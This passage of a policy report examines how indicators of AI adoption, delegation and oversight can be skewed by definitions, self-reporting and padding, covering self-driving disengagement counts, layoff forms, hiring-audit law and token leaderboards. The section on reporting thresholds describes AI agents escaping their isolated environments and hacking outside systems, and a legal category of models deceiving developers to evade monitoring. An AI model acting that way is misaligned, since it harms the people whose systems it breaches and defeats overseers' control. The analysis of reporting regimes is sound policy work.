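Anyone with enough skill can recompute the global average temperature, because the original readings are public. The 26% figure can't be checked this way from outside Anthropic. Even Epoch AI, which wrote the scale, would need the company's internal records to apply it to August's work. Governments can still weaken the temperature record if they stop paying for measurements. IGCC, a project that updates the main climate indicators every year, warns that they rest on more than 40 long-term datasets whose funding is being cut.

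The remaining protection is that temperature has a physical unit. A degree is the same size in Denver and Port Lincoln, whereas the line between "collaborates" and "leads" can shift with the rater. The tasks will also change as AI improves. Whenever companies change the rater or the list of tasks, they could use the method for moved weather stations, scoring the same few months both ways and publishing the difference. This would make the series more consistent, but it would not correct errors in the original ratings.

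The share of work that AI leads therefore has none of the four protections. An outside auditor with access to the records could provide some of them, but the company would still control the share itself.

### What people can still game

People can dispute whether the world has crossed 1.5°C without altering any temperature data, because the Paris Agreement doesn't say over what period to measure. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses the midpoint of a 20-year average, which removes the effect of unusually warm or cool years but confirms a crossing only ten years after it happens. In November 2026, Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026) reported a forecast from Copernicus, the EU's climate service, that both 2026 and the four-year average for 2023–2026 would exceed 1.5°C. Neither result would confirm a crossing under the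 IPCC's method.

The estimated date for crossing 1.5°C also depends on the dataset. Hausfather's central estimate in *What record global heat means for breaching the 1.5C warming limit* (2024) was 2027 with Berkeley Earth's data and 2033 with data from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Using an earlier pre-industrial baseline could add up to 0.2°C to the warming estimate, and Carbon Brief's *Global warming edges closer to Paris Agreement 1.5C limit* notes that this could shift the date by about a decade.

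Researchers have tried to narrow these choices. Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler (2025), in *A year above 1.5 °C signals that Earth is most probably within…*, found that a single year above 1.5 °C is an early sign of long-term warming crossing that level, unless countries cut emissions very sharply. Another group proposed combining the past ten years of observations with projections. The University of Leeds' *Leaders must agree on how to measure 1.5 °C of global warming* describes that group's call for a single agreed measure.

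The same problem affects forecasters over much shorter periods. In early November, *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) put the chance that 2026 would beat 2024 as the warmest year at 97% in Berkeley Earth's dataset and under 20% in ERA5, the Copernicus dataset. A question that asked only whether 2026 would be "the warmest year on record" could have two defensible answers, and someone who chose the dataset afterwards could choose between them without changing any readings.

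People can also tamper with a sensor, and prediction markets can make this profitable. Polymarket, where people bet on future events, offered daily contracts on the temperature in Paris and settled them with readings from one station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. DL News reported that the temperature recorded at the station rose sharply and quickly fell on the evenings of April 6 and April 15, 2026. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that betting on each of those days was more than double the usual volume for such contracts that month.

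One trader turned $119 into $21,398 on April 15. Oddity Central's *Gamblers Allegedly Tamper with Weather Station Sensors to Win Polymarket Bets* reported that the analytics firm Bubblemaps found no similar temperature spike at any other station in the Paris area. France's weather service, Météo-France, examined the instrument and its data, then filed a police complaint for tampering. These are strong grounds for suspicion, but the complaint does not establish who did it or how. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) mentioned a hair dryer, a lighter and coincidence as possible explanations.

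The airport temperature reading was easy to fake, even though it was in degrees and the gamblers didn't run the weather station, because the contracts depended on a single sensor that someone could apparently reach. Temperature is hard to fake only after analysts have combined thousands of readings and compared them with one another. A single number about one place is much more vulnerable, as Chinese cities' falsified air-quality readings also showed. A single company's delegation figure is more like the airport reading than the global average.

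Solar geoengineering would be a different kind of exception, because it would change the true temperature. The usual proposal is to spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. The planet would cool, but carbon dioxide would keep accumulating and acidifying the oceans. Temperature could then become a poor guide to the state of the climate even if every thermometer were accurate.

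Pollution has already had a weaker version of this effect. NASA cites an IPCC estimate that particles from burning fossil fuels have made the planet about 0.4°C cooler than it would otherwise be. In 2020, new rules cut sulphur emissions from large ships by about 85%, and Berkeley Earth thinks the cleaner air may explain some of the recent warming.

Whether geoengineering would count as gaming depends on what the temperature target is for. If the aim is to prevent dangerous heat, cooling the planet is real progress. If governments use temperature to judge how well they are controlling greenhouse gases, geoengineering would improve the number without improving that control. A large country might also be able to do this alone, which weakens the claim that no single actor can move the global average. But it could hardly do so in secret, and scientists could measure carbon dioxide and ocean acidity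 separately.

### A number that binds no one

Global temperature is hard to fake, but its main drawback is that it can't show whether any particular country has kept its promises. The world has been warming by about 0.2°C per decade. If a country that produces 1% of emissions stopped emitting, it would slow that warming by roughly 0.002°C per decade. Berkeley Earth's uncertainty for a single recent year is about 0.03°C, so neither complete success nor complete failure by that country would be visible in the global average.

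Governments are accountable for national emissions inventories that they compile themselves. For many sources, officials multiply a measure of activity, such as the number of gas wells, by an estimate of how much each well emits. The result is in tonnes, a physical unit, but officials can calculate it without anyone measuring the gas.

Measurements in the air can show how far off such estimates are. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018) combined measurements around individual facilities with checks from aircraft, and estimated that the US oil and gas industry released 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, about 60% more than the official inventory showed. The researchers thought the inventory probably missed large releases from malfunctioning equipment. That would be a flaw in the method rather than evidence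 of cheating, but a country or company under pressure would have little reason to fix it quickly.

The methane study also suggests that a figure can be used to hold an operator accountable and still have some protection against gaming. A figure for one gas field has to respond to what its operator does, or it couldn't be used to judge the operator. But outsiders can still control the instruments, use a physical unit and publish enough data for others to repeat the calculation. Likewise, an AI company will always be able to move its own delegation figure, so a regulator who wants to hold the company responsible has to rely on the other protections.

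### AI quantities that outsiders can measure

Several numbers about AI have more of these protections than a company's rating of its own work.

| Quantity | Can one company move it? | Who measures it? | Can outsiders recompute it? | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | Hardly | Mostly weather services | Yes | Degrees |
| Share of work AI leads | Yes, its own figure | The company | No | Ratings |
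| Chip sales | A large buyer or seller can | Sellers | Partly, from company accounts | Chips or money |
| Data-centre power | Yes, at its own sites | Usually the electricity supplier | Partly, from grid records | Kilowatt-hours |
| Household surveys | Hardly | Statistical offices or pollsters | Yes, with a new survey | Answers |

Both buyer and seller keep records of chip sales, so comparing their accounts could expose a false figure. But the same chips can answer customers' questions or run experiments for an AI researcher. Sales could double because a chatbot became popular, with no change in how much research a company delegates to AI. Sales figures also exclude chips that a company makes for itself, and they don't measure how intensively it uses the chips it already owns.

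Electricity use is measured more reliably than reported AI use, because the supplier that bills a data centre has its own reason to measure consumption accurately. A company would also find it hard to run many more AI agents without using more power somewhere. But more efficient chips or models can let delegation rise while power use stays flat. A data centre may also serve many customers, and the meter records only their total. To find out how much power goes to autonomous research, a regulator would need the company's own breakdown, which the supplier does not measure.

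Of the measures of AI use, household surveys are built most like the global temperature record. Thousands of people answer, few of them have anything to gain from the result, and another pollster can ask the same questions. Surveys could help track how ordinary workers delegate tasks to AI, but they are almost useless for tracking the automation of AI R&D, because so few people work in AI R&D. If leading AI companies employed 20,000 people in a country of 270 million adults, a random survey of 10,000 adults would on average include fewer than one of them. Respondents may also disagree about what counts as using AI, or not know that a program they use contains it.

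Researchers can ask people in surveys whether they check what AI produces, although some will claim to be more careful than they are. Chip sales and electricity use can't show whether people check, because an AI agent uses the same computing power to write a piece of code whether an engineer later spends an hour studying it or approves it unread.

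## Choosing what counts as an AI decision, an AI effect or a human intervention

A company can lower an official figure without making a false statement if it decides which cases fall inside the definition. Suppose an AI developer has to report how often its staff step in to stop an AI agent. In the first year they step in 200 times. The company judges that half of these meet the legal definition, so it reports 100. The next year staff step in 220 times, but the company's lawyers have reread the definition and now think only 40% qualify, so the company reports 88. The regulator sees a 12% fall, although staff stepped in 10% more often.

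In general,

reported count = actual cases × share the reporter judges to be in scope

and outsiders see only the reported count. An auditor who examines all 88 reports will find them accurate, because the problem lies in the 132 cases that the company left out. Fines for false statements, which made hiding expensive in the earlier model, have little effect here. The company may also be right. A vague definition has several honest readings, and an outsider often can't tell a careful reading from a convenient one.

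### What new wording did when nobody was gaming

The US Census Bureau has shown, largely by accident, how far a definition alone can move an AI figure. From September 2023 to October 2025, its Business Trends and Outlook Survey asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. In November 2025, the Bureau changed the question to ask about use in "any of its business functions". According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the measured rate had climbed slowly to about 10% under the old question and jumped to 17% under the new one.

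Many firms already used AI in marketing, administration or finance, and the old question had left those uses out. Firms had not suddenly bought a lot of software, and they had no reason to misreport, since no duty or penalty depended on their answers. Under the old question, the rate was about 7% in early 2025 and rose roughly three points over most of a year. It then rose seven points at once when the wording changed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

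Even the 17% figure depends on how the Bureau words its question. The main European survey lists eight AI technologies and asks firms whether they use any of them for any purpose. European firms are about five times as likely to report using AI for any purpose as for production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied that ratio to the American figure of 7% for production and got 34%, twice the 17% from the Bureau's new question. They suspect that fewer firms say yes to a single general question with a few examples than to a list.

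The measured rate of AI adoption also depends on how firms are weighted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, used the same survey and found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Which figure to use depends on whether the question is how many businesses have adopted AI or how many people work for those businesses.

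These differences misled specialists, even though the exact wording of the question had been public throughout. Surveys of workers found that 35% to 40% used AI on the job, while the firm survey showed 5% to 7%, and several early papers concluded that AI was spreading slowly through firms. The St. Louis Fed economists now think the gap was mostly illusory.

The Bureau changed the question for everyone at once and announced the change, so anyone who plots the series can mark the break. A company that reinterprets a definition changes only its own figure and doesn't have to tell anyone. If a change of wording can raise a carefully run national statistic by 70%, a forecaster should hesitate to treat a similar jump in one company's self-report as a change in what the company does.

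### Employers who judge themselves outside the law

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results on its website and notify job seekers. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

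All of this applies only if the employer has such a tool, and the employer makes that judgement. The city's rules cover software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion, which means that the employer does at least one of the following:

- relies on the software's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, such as a recruiter's opinion.

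Two employers can therefore run identical software and have different legal duties. If an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and a written exercise 30%, it needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. If the employer merges the interview and the exercise into one "human assessment" worth 60%, the score is not the heaviest criterion and the employer no longer needs an audit, even though every applicant gets the same result as before.

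*Null Compliance* (2024) tested how the law worked in its first months. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired recent Cornell University graduates or ranked among the country's top providers of internships. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched the employers' websites and their pages on job sites as an applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked what the students found and wrote to the employers in case the search had missed anything.

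One study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers in its sample then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so the rate could differ in workplaces such as warehouses or shops.

The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for the 95% of employers with no audit that they could find, because a missing audit did not prove that an employer was breaking the law. The employer might not use the kind of tool the law covered, or might have decided that its software was exempt. It might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor because the auditing industry was new. It might have emailed its notices to applicants, or put its documents somewhere the students didn't look. It may also have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Because the researchers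 didn't know how many employers had tools that the law covered, they could count only the employers that complied.

The replies suggest that the law's scope mattered a great deal. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York City jobs in order to comply. That is a real change in behaviour, but it would also show up as a missing audit. Another employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its software was not the kind of tool the law meant.

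The published audits also look like a favourable selection. Auditors compare groups with an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long suspected discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8. Nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8. Several also said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

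*Null Compliance* gives a legal motive for this. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but anyone who wants to sue under other discrimination laws can use a bad ratio on a public website as evidence. A year of fines at the top rate comes to $547,500, and a discrimination case can cost far more. The researchers could not prove that employers were withholding bad results, and most of the sampled employers may have had decent software.

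New York City did little to find violations of its AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, and the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. City officials had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but its hotline staff misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

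So the official count of violations was wrong too, though apparently through neglect. According to DLA Piper, officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better reviews would catch defective audits, but they would not show which of the employers that published no audit should have published one. To find out, officials would have to look at how employers use their software, and the interviews and demonstrations the city has promised could help.

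### A box that no employer has ticked

New York State has tried to count an effect of AI instead of its use. American employers must give advance notice of mass layoffs under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws. In March 2025 New York's Department of Labor added a question to its notice form. According to the National Law Review, employers must tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then name the technology.

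GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reported that New York had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers by February 2026, affecting nearly 28,300 workers. None of the notices gave AI as a reason. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reported on December 3, 2026, that still no notice had cited AI in the year since the change.

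Chance is unlikely to explain why all 162 employers left the box blank. If each had a 5% probability of ticking it at least once, the probability that none would do so would be 0.95¹⁶², or about 1 in 4,000. Either automation hardly ever contributes to large layoffs in New York, or employers don't tick the box when it does.

Employers have been much more willing to mention AI in public. Giella cites figures from the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announcements of job cuts across the United States. By the end of November 2026, it had counted 142,393 cuts that year attributed to AI, or 21% of all cuts, compared with 54,694 at the same point in 2025.

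Employers may be advertising AI to investors while leaving it off a form that unions and legislators may read. Alternatively, the public figure could be inflated. Automation sounds better than falling sales, so some employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

There are also innocent explanations for the blanks. WARN notices cover only large layoffs, and an employer that automates gradually may just stop replacing people who leave. Managers may not know whether AI contributed. It is also unclear whether automation has contributed to layoffs when a company cuts 200 jobs to pay for data centres. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, thinks the state has not explained what counts or whether employers have to answer, and he expects the checkbox to mean little until it does.

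Other states use different wording. California's SB 951, signed in September 2026, will require disclosure when a mass layoff is "caused by" AI or other automated technology, according to the employment law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The law takes effect in July 2027, and the state will publish quarterly totals. Under Connecticut's new rules, which took effect in October, the test is whether a layoff is connected to AI or other technological change.

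A company that loses a large customer and has to cut 200 jobs might choose its support staff because a chatbot can now handle most of their work. Automation would have contributed to those layoffs and be connected to them, but the company could say in good faith that the lost customer caused them. If California records fewer AI layoffs per worker than Connecticut, the difference could be due entirely to the states' wording.

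New York's legislature has passed a bill, the AI Labor Information Act, that would require employers to report much more. Listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would report every year on the workers they displaced because of AI, the hours they cut and the jobs they chose not to refill. They would also describe how people oversee their AI systems. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) set out these requirements in August, when the bill was waiting for the governor's signature. Asking about unfilled jobs would close one of the innocent gaps in the layoff form, but each employer would still decide for itself what "because of AI" means.

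### Counting takeovers of self-driving cars

Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every year their test miles and their "disengagements", which are, roughly, occasions when the car stops driving itself and a person takes over. The number of disengagements is an oversight indicator that depends on the reporting company's judgement.

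A takeover counts only if the company detects a failure of the self-driving technology or if safe operation requires the test driver to take immediate control. Takeovers made because the test is ending or because the driver wants a smoother ride do not count.

The word "requires" is hard to apply because a good test driver takes over before anything goes wrong, so nobody sees what the car would have done. Google, whose project later became Waymo, replayed takeovers in a simulator to predict how the car would have behaved if the driver had left it alone. In its first report, covering the period to November 2015, Google listed 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles. It also said that its cars switched out of self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, and that the vast majority of these switches were routine and unrelated to safety.

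That was probably true. A car that hands over control in a car park has not failed, and a count of every switch of control would mostly measure how many trips the cars made. But the published figure covered only a small fraction of events, which the company had selected using its own software and its own view of what was dangerous.

Apple's report for 2018 shows how much the disengagement rate depends on which events are counted. Apple had been counting nearly everything, and its cars averaged about one disengagement per 1.1 miles over the year. In July 2018 it began to count separately what it called "important disengagements", which might have led to an accident or a breach of traffic rules. It recorded 28 of these in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. Apple's software may have improved that summer, but it is very unlikely to have improved by a factor of more than a thousand.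 Apple explained the change in its letter to the DMV, so a careful reader could see both figures.

Companies can also keep whole vehicles out of the count. The rules apply to cars that can drive themselves without constant human supervision, not to driver-assistance systems. Tesla told the DMV that the software it sells as "Full Self-Driving" was driver assistance, because the person at the wheel had to supervise it at all times. It reported no autonomous test miles in California for 2020 or 2021, although customers were using the software on public roads. This was a reasonable reading of the rules, but it left the state without takeover figures for one of the most widely used systems of this kind. The reports also cover only testing, so they leave out a company's miles once it carries passengers under a commercial permit.

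#### How easier roads lower the rate

A company that counts every takeover honestly can still improve its rate by choosing where to test. Suppose a car needs 2 takeovers per 1,000 miles on city streets and 0.1 per 1,000 miles on highways. If a share w of its miles are in the city, its overall rate is

rate = 2w + 0.1(1 − w)

In the first year the company drives 100,000 miles, 80% of them in the city. In the second year it drives the same distance with the same software, but only 20% of it in the city.

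| | City miles | Highway miles | City takeovers | Highway takeovers | Takeovers per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 160 | 2 | 1.62 |
| Year 2, same car | 20,000 | 80,000 | 40 | 8 | 0.48 |
| Year 2, worse car | 20,000 | 80,000 | 50 | 16 | 0.66 |

The rate falls by 70% although the car performs the same as before. In the last row, the car performs worse on both kinds of road, with 2.5 takeovers per 1,000 city miles and 0.2 per 1,000 highway miles, but the overall rate still falls by 59%.

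A regulator can correct for this by asking for the rate on each kind of road separately and weighting both years by the same mix of roads. With the first year's mix, the worse car's rate is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 2.04, a 26% rise on 1.62. The correction is less reliable when the categories are broad, since "city streets" could mean the centre of San Francisco or a wide suburban road at ten in the morning.

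Companies also change their mix of test driving for good reasons. Waymo went from one disengagement per 29,945 miles in 2020 to one per 7,965 in 2021, while it was expanding its testing in San Francisco. Harder streets probably explain part of the increase in the disengagement rate, and a company that cared mainly about the figure would have avoided them.

Delegation indicators have the same weakness. On Epoch AI's scale, a company whose research shifts towards tasks that AI already leads will report a higher share of AI-led work, even if it does each task the same way as before.

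#### Rankings and what companies said about them

The DMV published the reports, and journalists used them to rank companies by miles per disengagement. Baidu, the Chinese search company, ranked first for 2019 with one disengagement per 18,050 miles, compared with one per 206 miles the year before. Waymo had one per 13,219 miles in 2019, and Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, had one per 12,221.

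Baidu's lead rested on six disengagements in 108,300 miles. If disengagements happen at random at a steady rate, that count is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement. Both rivals' averages are well inside that range, so the figures could not show which company had the best car even if all three had counted disengagements in the same way and driven on the same roads.

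Companies near the top of the table also objected, which makes the objections harder to dismiss as resentment over poor rankings. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's president, argued in a January 2020 essay, "The Disengagement Myth", that the metric was a poor measure of whether a car was ready for commercial use. He pointed out that drivers take over out of caution or courtesy as well as to correct mistakes, and that well-marked highways are not comparable with a crowded city. Waymo said the following month that the figures gave no useful insight into its system or how it compared with others.

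The companies that objected to the metric had a point about safety. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will have more takeovers and fewer crashes, yet a league table of takeovers ranks it below a company whose drivers wait. Once investors read the table, the cautious company has a reason to relax its instructions or to classify more takeovers as unnecessary. Still, companies that dislike a metric rarely volunteer a harsher one, and without the reports the public would have known even less about these tests. One company's figures over time can be informative if its roads, driver instructions and counting rules stay the same.

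The DMV has replaced the free-form letters that companies used to write with a standard form, which gives the date of each disengagement, the kind of road, who initiated the disengagement and what caused it. This makes the reports roughly comparable, but the form lists only the events that the company has judged to be disengagements.

In April 2025 the DMV proposed a larger change, which would replace the disengagement report with reports of driving system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck in the road. Some of these leave much less to judgement. A regulator can define hard braking as a rate of deceleration, for example, and the car's instruments record it whether or not anyone thinks it important. Companies would still partly decide what counts as a system failure.

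### A breach below the reporting threshold

In 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped the isolated environments meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

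The statute's definition makes that conclusion easy to understand. It covers four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
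- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If an agent breaks out of its environment and into another company's computers without injuring anybody, the third category does not apply. The fourth does not require an injury, but someone must judge whether the agent deceived its developer, whether the test was designed to provoke the deception, and whether the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer makes these judgements first and has most of the evidence.

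The officials agreed that the incident fell outside the threshold, so OpenAI's reading need not have been self-serving. OpenAI also published a technical report on the breach and let outside investigators examine it. But an official count of critical safety incidents would leave out one of the best-known AI security failures of the year. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition. A legislator would therefore be wrong to treat a low count as evidence that companies had their agents under control.

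When disclosure is voluntary, companies also choose when to disclose and whom to tell. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

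Stricter deadlines will not fix the incident count, because incidents outside the legal definition have no reporting deadline. California gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours when their laws take effect at the start of 2027, but they use essentially the same definition as California.

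Europe's rules are broader on paper but no clearer about borderline cases. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", and OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI may not have had to report the breach, because the Act's definition lists death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission includes cybersecurity breaches in its guidance, but the guidance isn't binding.

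GovAI recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. This wider scope would sharply increase the number of reported incidents in the first year, as reported AI use increased when the Census Bureau changed its question. The companies with the best monitoring would probably report the most, so a regulator who penalised high counts would encourage companies to monitor less carefully. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours to protect companies that report early and candidly.

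A near-miss rule would also give developers a new threshold to interpret, since someone has to decide how close an agent came to causing harm. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve and to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. With those records, investigators could examine events a company had not reported as well as those it had.

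## Activity performed only to move the number

An indicator can mislead even when every event it counts took place and fits the definition. An employee asks an AI system a question and ignores the answer. An engineer opens an AI-written change and approves it without reading it. The logs record both events accurately, so an auditor who compares a company's report with its logs will find nothing wrong. But usage figures are meant to measure work done by AI, and approval figures are meant to measure checks made by people, and these events involved neither.

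This kind of padding takes little effort and carries almost no legal risk, because nobody has made a false statement. It can inflate indicators of delegation or oversight. The best-documented cases of inflated AI use come from companies that tracked their own staff.

### Rankings by token use

In spring 2026 a Meta employee built a dashboard, "Claudeonomics", that ranked colleagues by how many tokens they used. It covered more than 85,000 people, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". According to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), usage passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user averaged 281 billion. If that is a 30-day figure, one person used about 400 times as much as the average employee. The dashboard came down two days after the news site The Information wrote about it. Meta said the creator decided to take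 it down and that the company had not asked for this.

Engineers at Meta told *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that many colleagues ran AI agents for little or no result. They also said that the prompts of people at the top of the ranking clearly showed they were producing throwaway work. The engineers spoke anonymously, and no outsider has counted how many of the 60 trillion tokens were wasted.

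Claudeonomics was an employee's own project, but Meta also had an official token dashboard for engineers. Its head of personnel had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. Later in the year, Gizmodo relayed a report that engineers had been told token counts and AI adoption dashboards would no longer be part of evaluations. This implies that at least some evaluations had included them.

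Token use may also have affected who lost their jobs. In July, 26 Meta employees sued the company over its decision to cut about 8,000 jobs. According to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* (2026), they claim that Meta chose people partly by token use and other activity data, which put anyone who had taken medical or family leave at a disadvantage. Meta replied that people, not AI, made the decisions. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that the court denied the employees' initial request but left open a preliminary injunction after further evidence. The claim is unproven, but if it is right, staff had a strong reason to keep their agents busy, and an accurate count of zero tokens could have hurt someone who was on leave.

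A group of Amazon employees built a similar ranking, KiroRank, to encourage colleagues to use AI. Insiders told the Financial Times that staff had given agents unnecessary tasks to climb it. heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports Amazon's reply that the ranking was a beta version the company had never approved. Amazon shut it down on May 29, according to Fortune (2026). The official explanation was that the ranking had achieved its goal, but Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly told staff that inflated use had cost the company money. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," he told them.

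Several Amazon employees admitted to 404 Media that they cheated, one of them after managers complained about that employee's low AI use. Amazon had told staff that token use would not count in performance reviews. But Roytburg (2026) notes in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that several employees thought managers were watching it anyway, and the company had a target for 80% of its developers to use AI every week. So a promise to ignore a number may not stop it from becoming a target if employees doubt the promise.

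Salesforce made token spending a formal expectation. An engineer there told Gergely that a company tool showed a minimum monthly spend, then $100 on one AI coding product and $70 on another, and that staff could look up any colleague's spending. Some asked the AI to build things they would never use. Many checked their colleagues' figures and aimed slightly above the average, which can push the average up indefinitely. If everyone spends 5% more each month than the previous month's average, spending will be 80% higher after a year even if nobody has found a new use for AI.

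A Microsoft engineer described padding usage for a different reason, which was to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked AI for answers that were already in the documentation and had it prototype features that nobody intended to build.

LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026) reports a survey in which 58% of respondents said their organisation measured the impact of AI by token use, though 57% said this was an ineffective way to gauge its value. Some companies now limit use instead. Rogelberg's *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (2026) reports that Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped employees at $1,500 a month. A forecaster who treats token use as a measure of delegation could therefore see a boom and a slowdown that reflect company rules more than AI's capabilities.

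Amazon has replaced token counts with "normalised deployments", which measure how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. The new measure is harder to inflate with pointless questions, but someone at Amazon now has to decide which code is meaningful.

### How much of the use was padding

Press reports can show that padding happens, but not how common it is. The best measurement is in *When Less Is More* by Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), who had the full text of every question that staff at a large medical-device company in China asked the company's AI assistant.

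The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 office, sales and technical staff in March 2025. Only 15% tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Staff who missed the target got a warning, and repeat offenders faced a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay.

The rule did get people to use the tool, and 46% had used it at least once by the end of April. But 31% of the queries under the 200-query rule either repeated the employee's own earlier questions exactly or had nothing to do with work. Few people went far beyond the target, and each of the last workdays of the month had more than twice as many queries as a workday in the first half.

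The 31% is only an estimate of padding. Gong and colleagues counted a query as a repeat only if the wording was identical, so they would have missed someone who changed one word each time. They may also have counted some genuine requests as padding, such as one from an employee who wanted a recipe.

An unclear memo from headquarters made a better test possible. In July the company halved the target to 100 after staff complained about the time it took, without looking at what they were asking. Some branches treated the memo as an instruction and others as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched at once, others followed later, and 15 kept the old target until at least the end of the year. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare staff under the two targets in the same month.

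| Monthly queries per employee | Change after the target fell from 200 to 100 |
|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 |
| Repeated or off-task | −26.0 |
| Work-related and not repeated | −2.7 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Total queries fell by 30%, but about 90% of the lost queries had been repeated or off-task, so an executive who saw only the total would have overestimated the decline in useful AI use. Sales per salesperson rose by 7%, perhaps because people spent less time filling the quota. That result comes from only eight branches, and the data cannot separate the effect of saved time from that of better use of the tool. Still, the extra queries probably did the company little good.

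Gong and colleagues needed the text of the queries to find this out. They would have learned much less from token counts, as a study of the software company JetBrains suggests. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) followed 404 engineers for five weeks and compared their token use with their commits, the saved changes they made to the company's code. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th.

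The heavy users were not necessarily padding. In a separate survey at the company, technical staff reported in nearly nine out of ten evaluations of AI agents that they had also used them for tasks other than coding, such as research and planning. Agarwal and colleagues regard the reports of padding elsewhere as anecdotal. But usage varies so much among ordinary engineers that someone who wasted nine tokens out of ten would be hard to spot from the totals. A company can look at what the tokens were for. Shopify's head of engineering, for example, told Gergely that he checks with the biggest spenders. A regulator who receives only a total can't check how the tokens were used.

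The same caution applies to ARI's proposal that AI developers report the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. A meter can show that the computers ran, but not whether an experiment was useful or an agent repeated it overnight for no reason.

### When people did the work credited to AI

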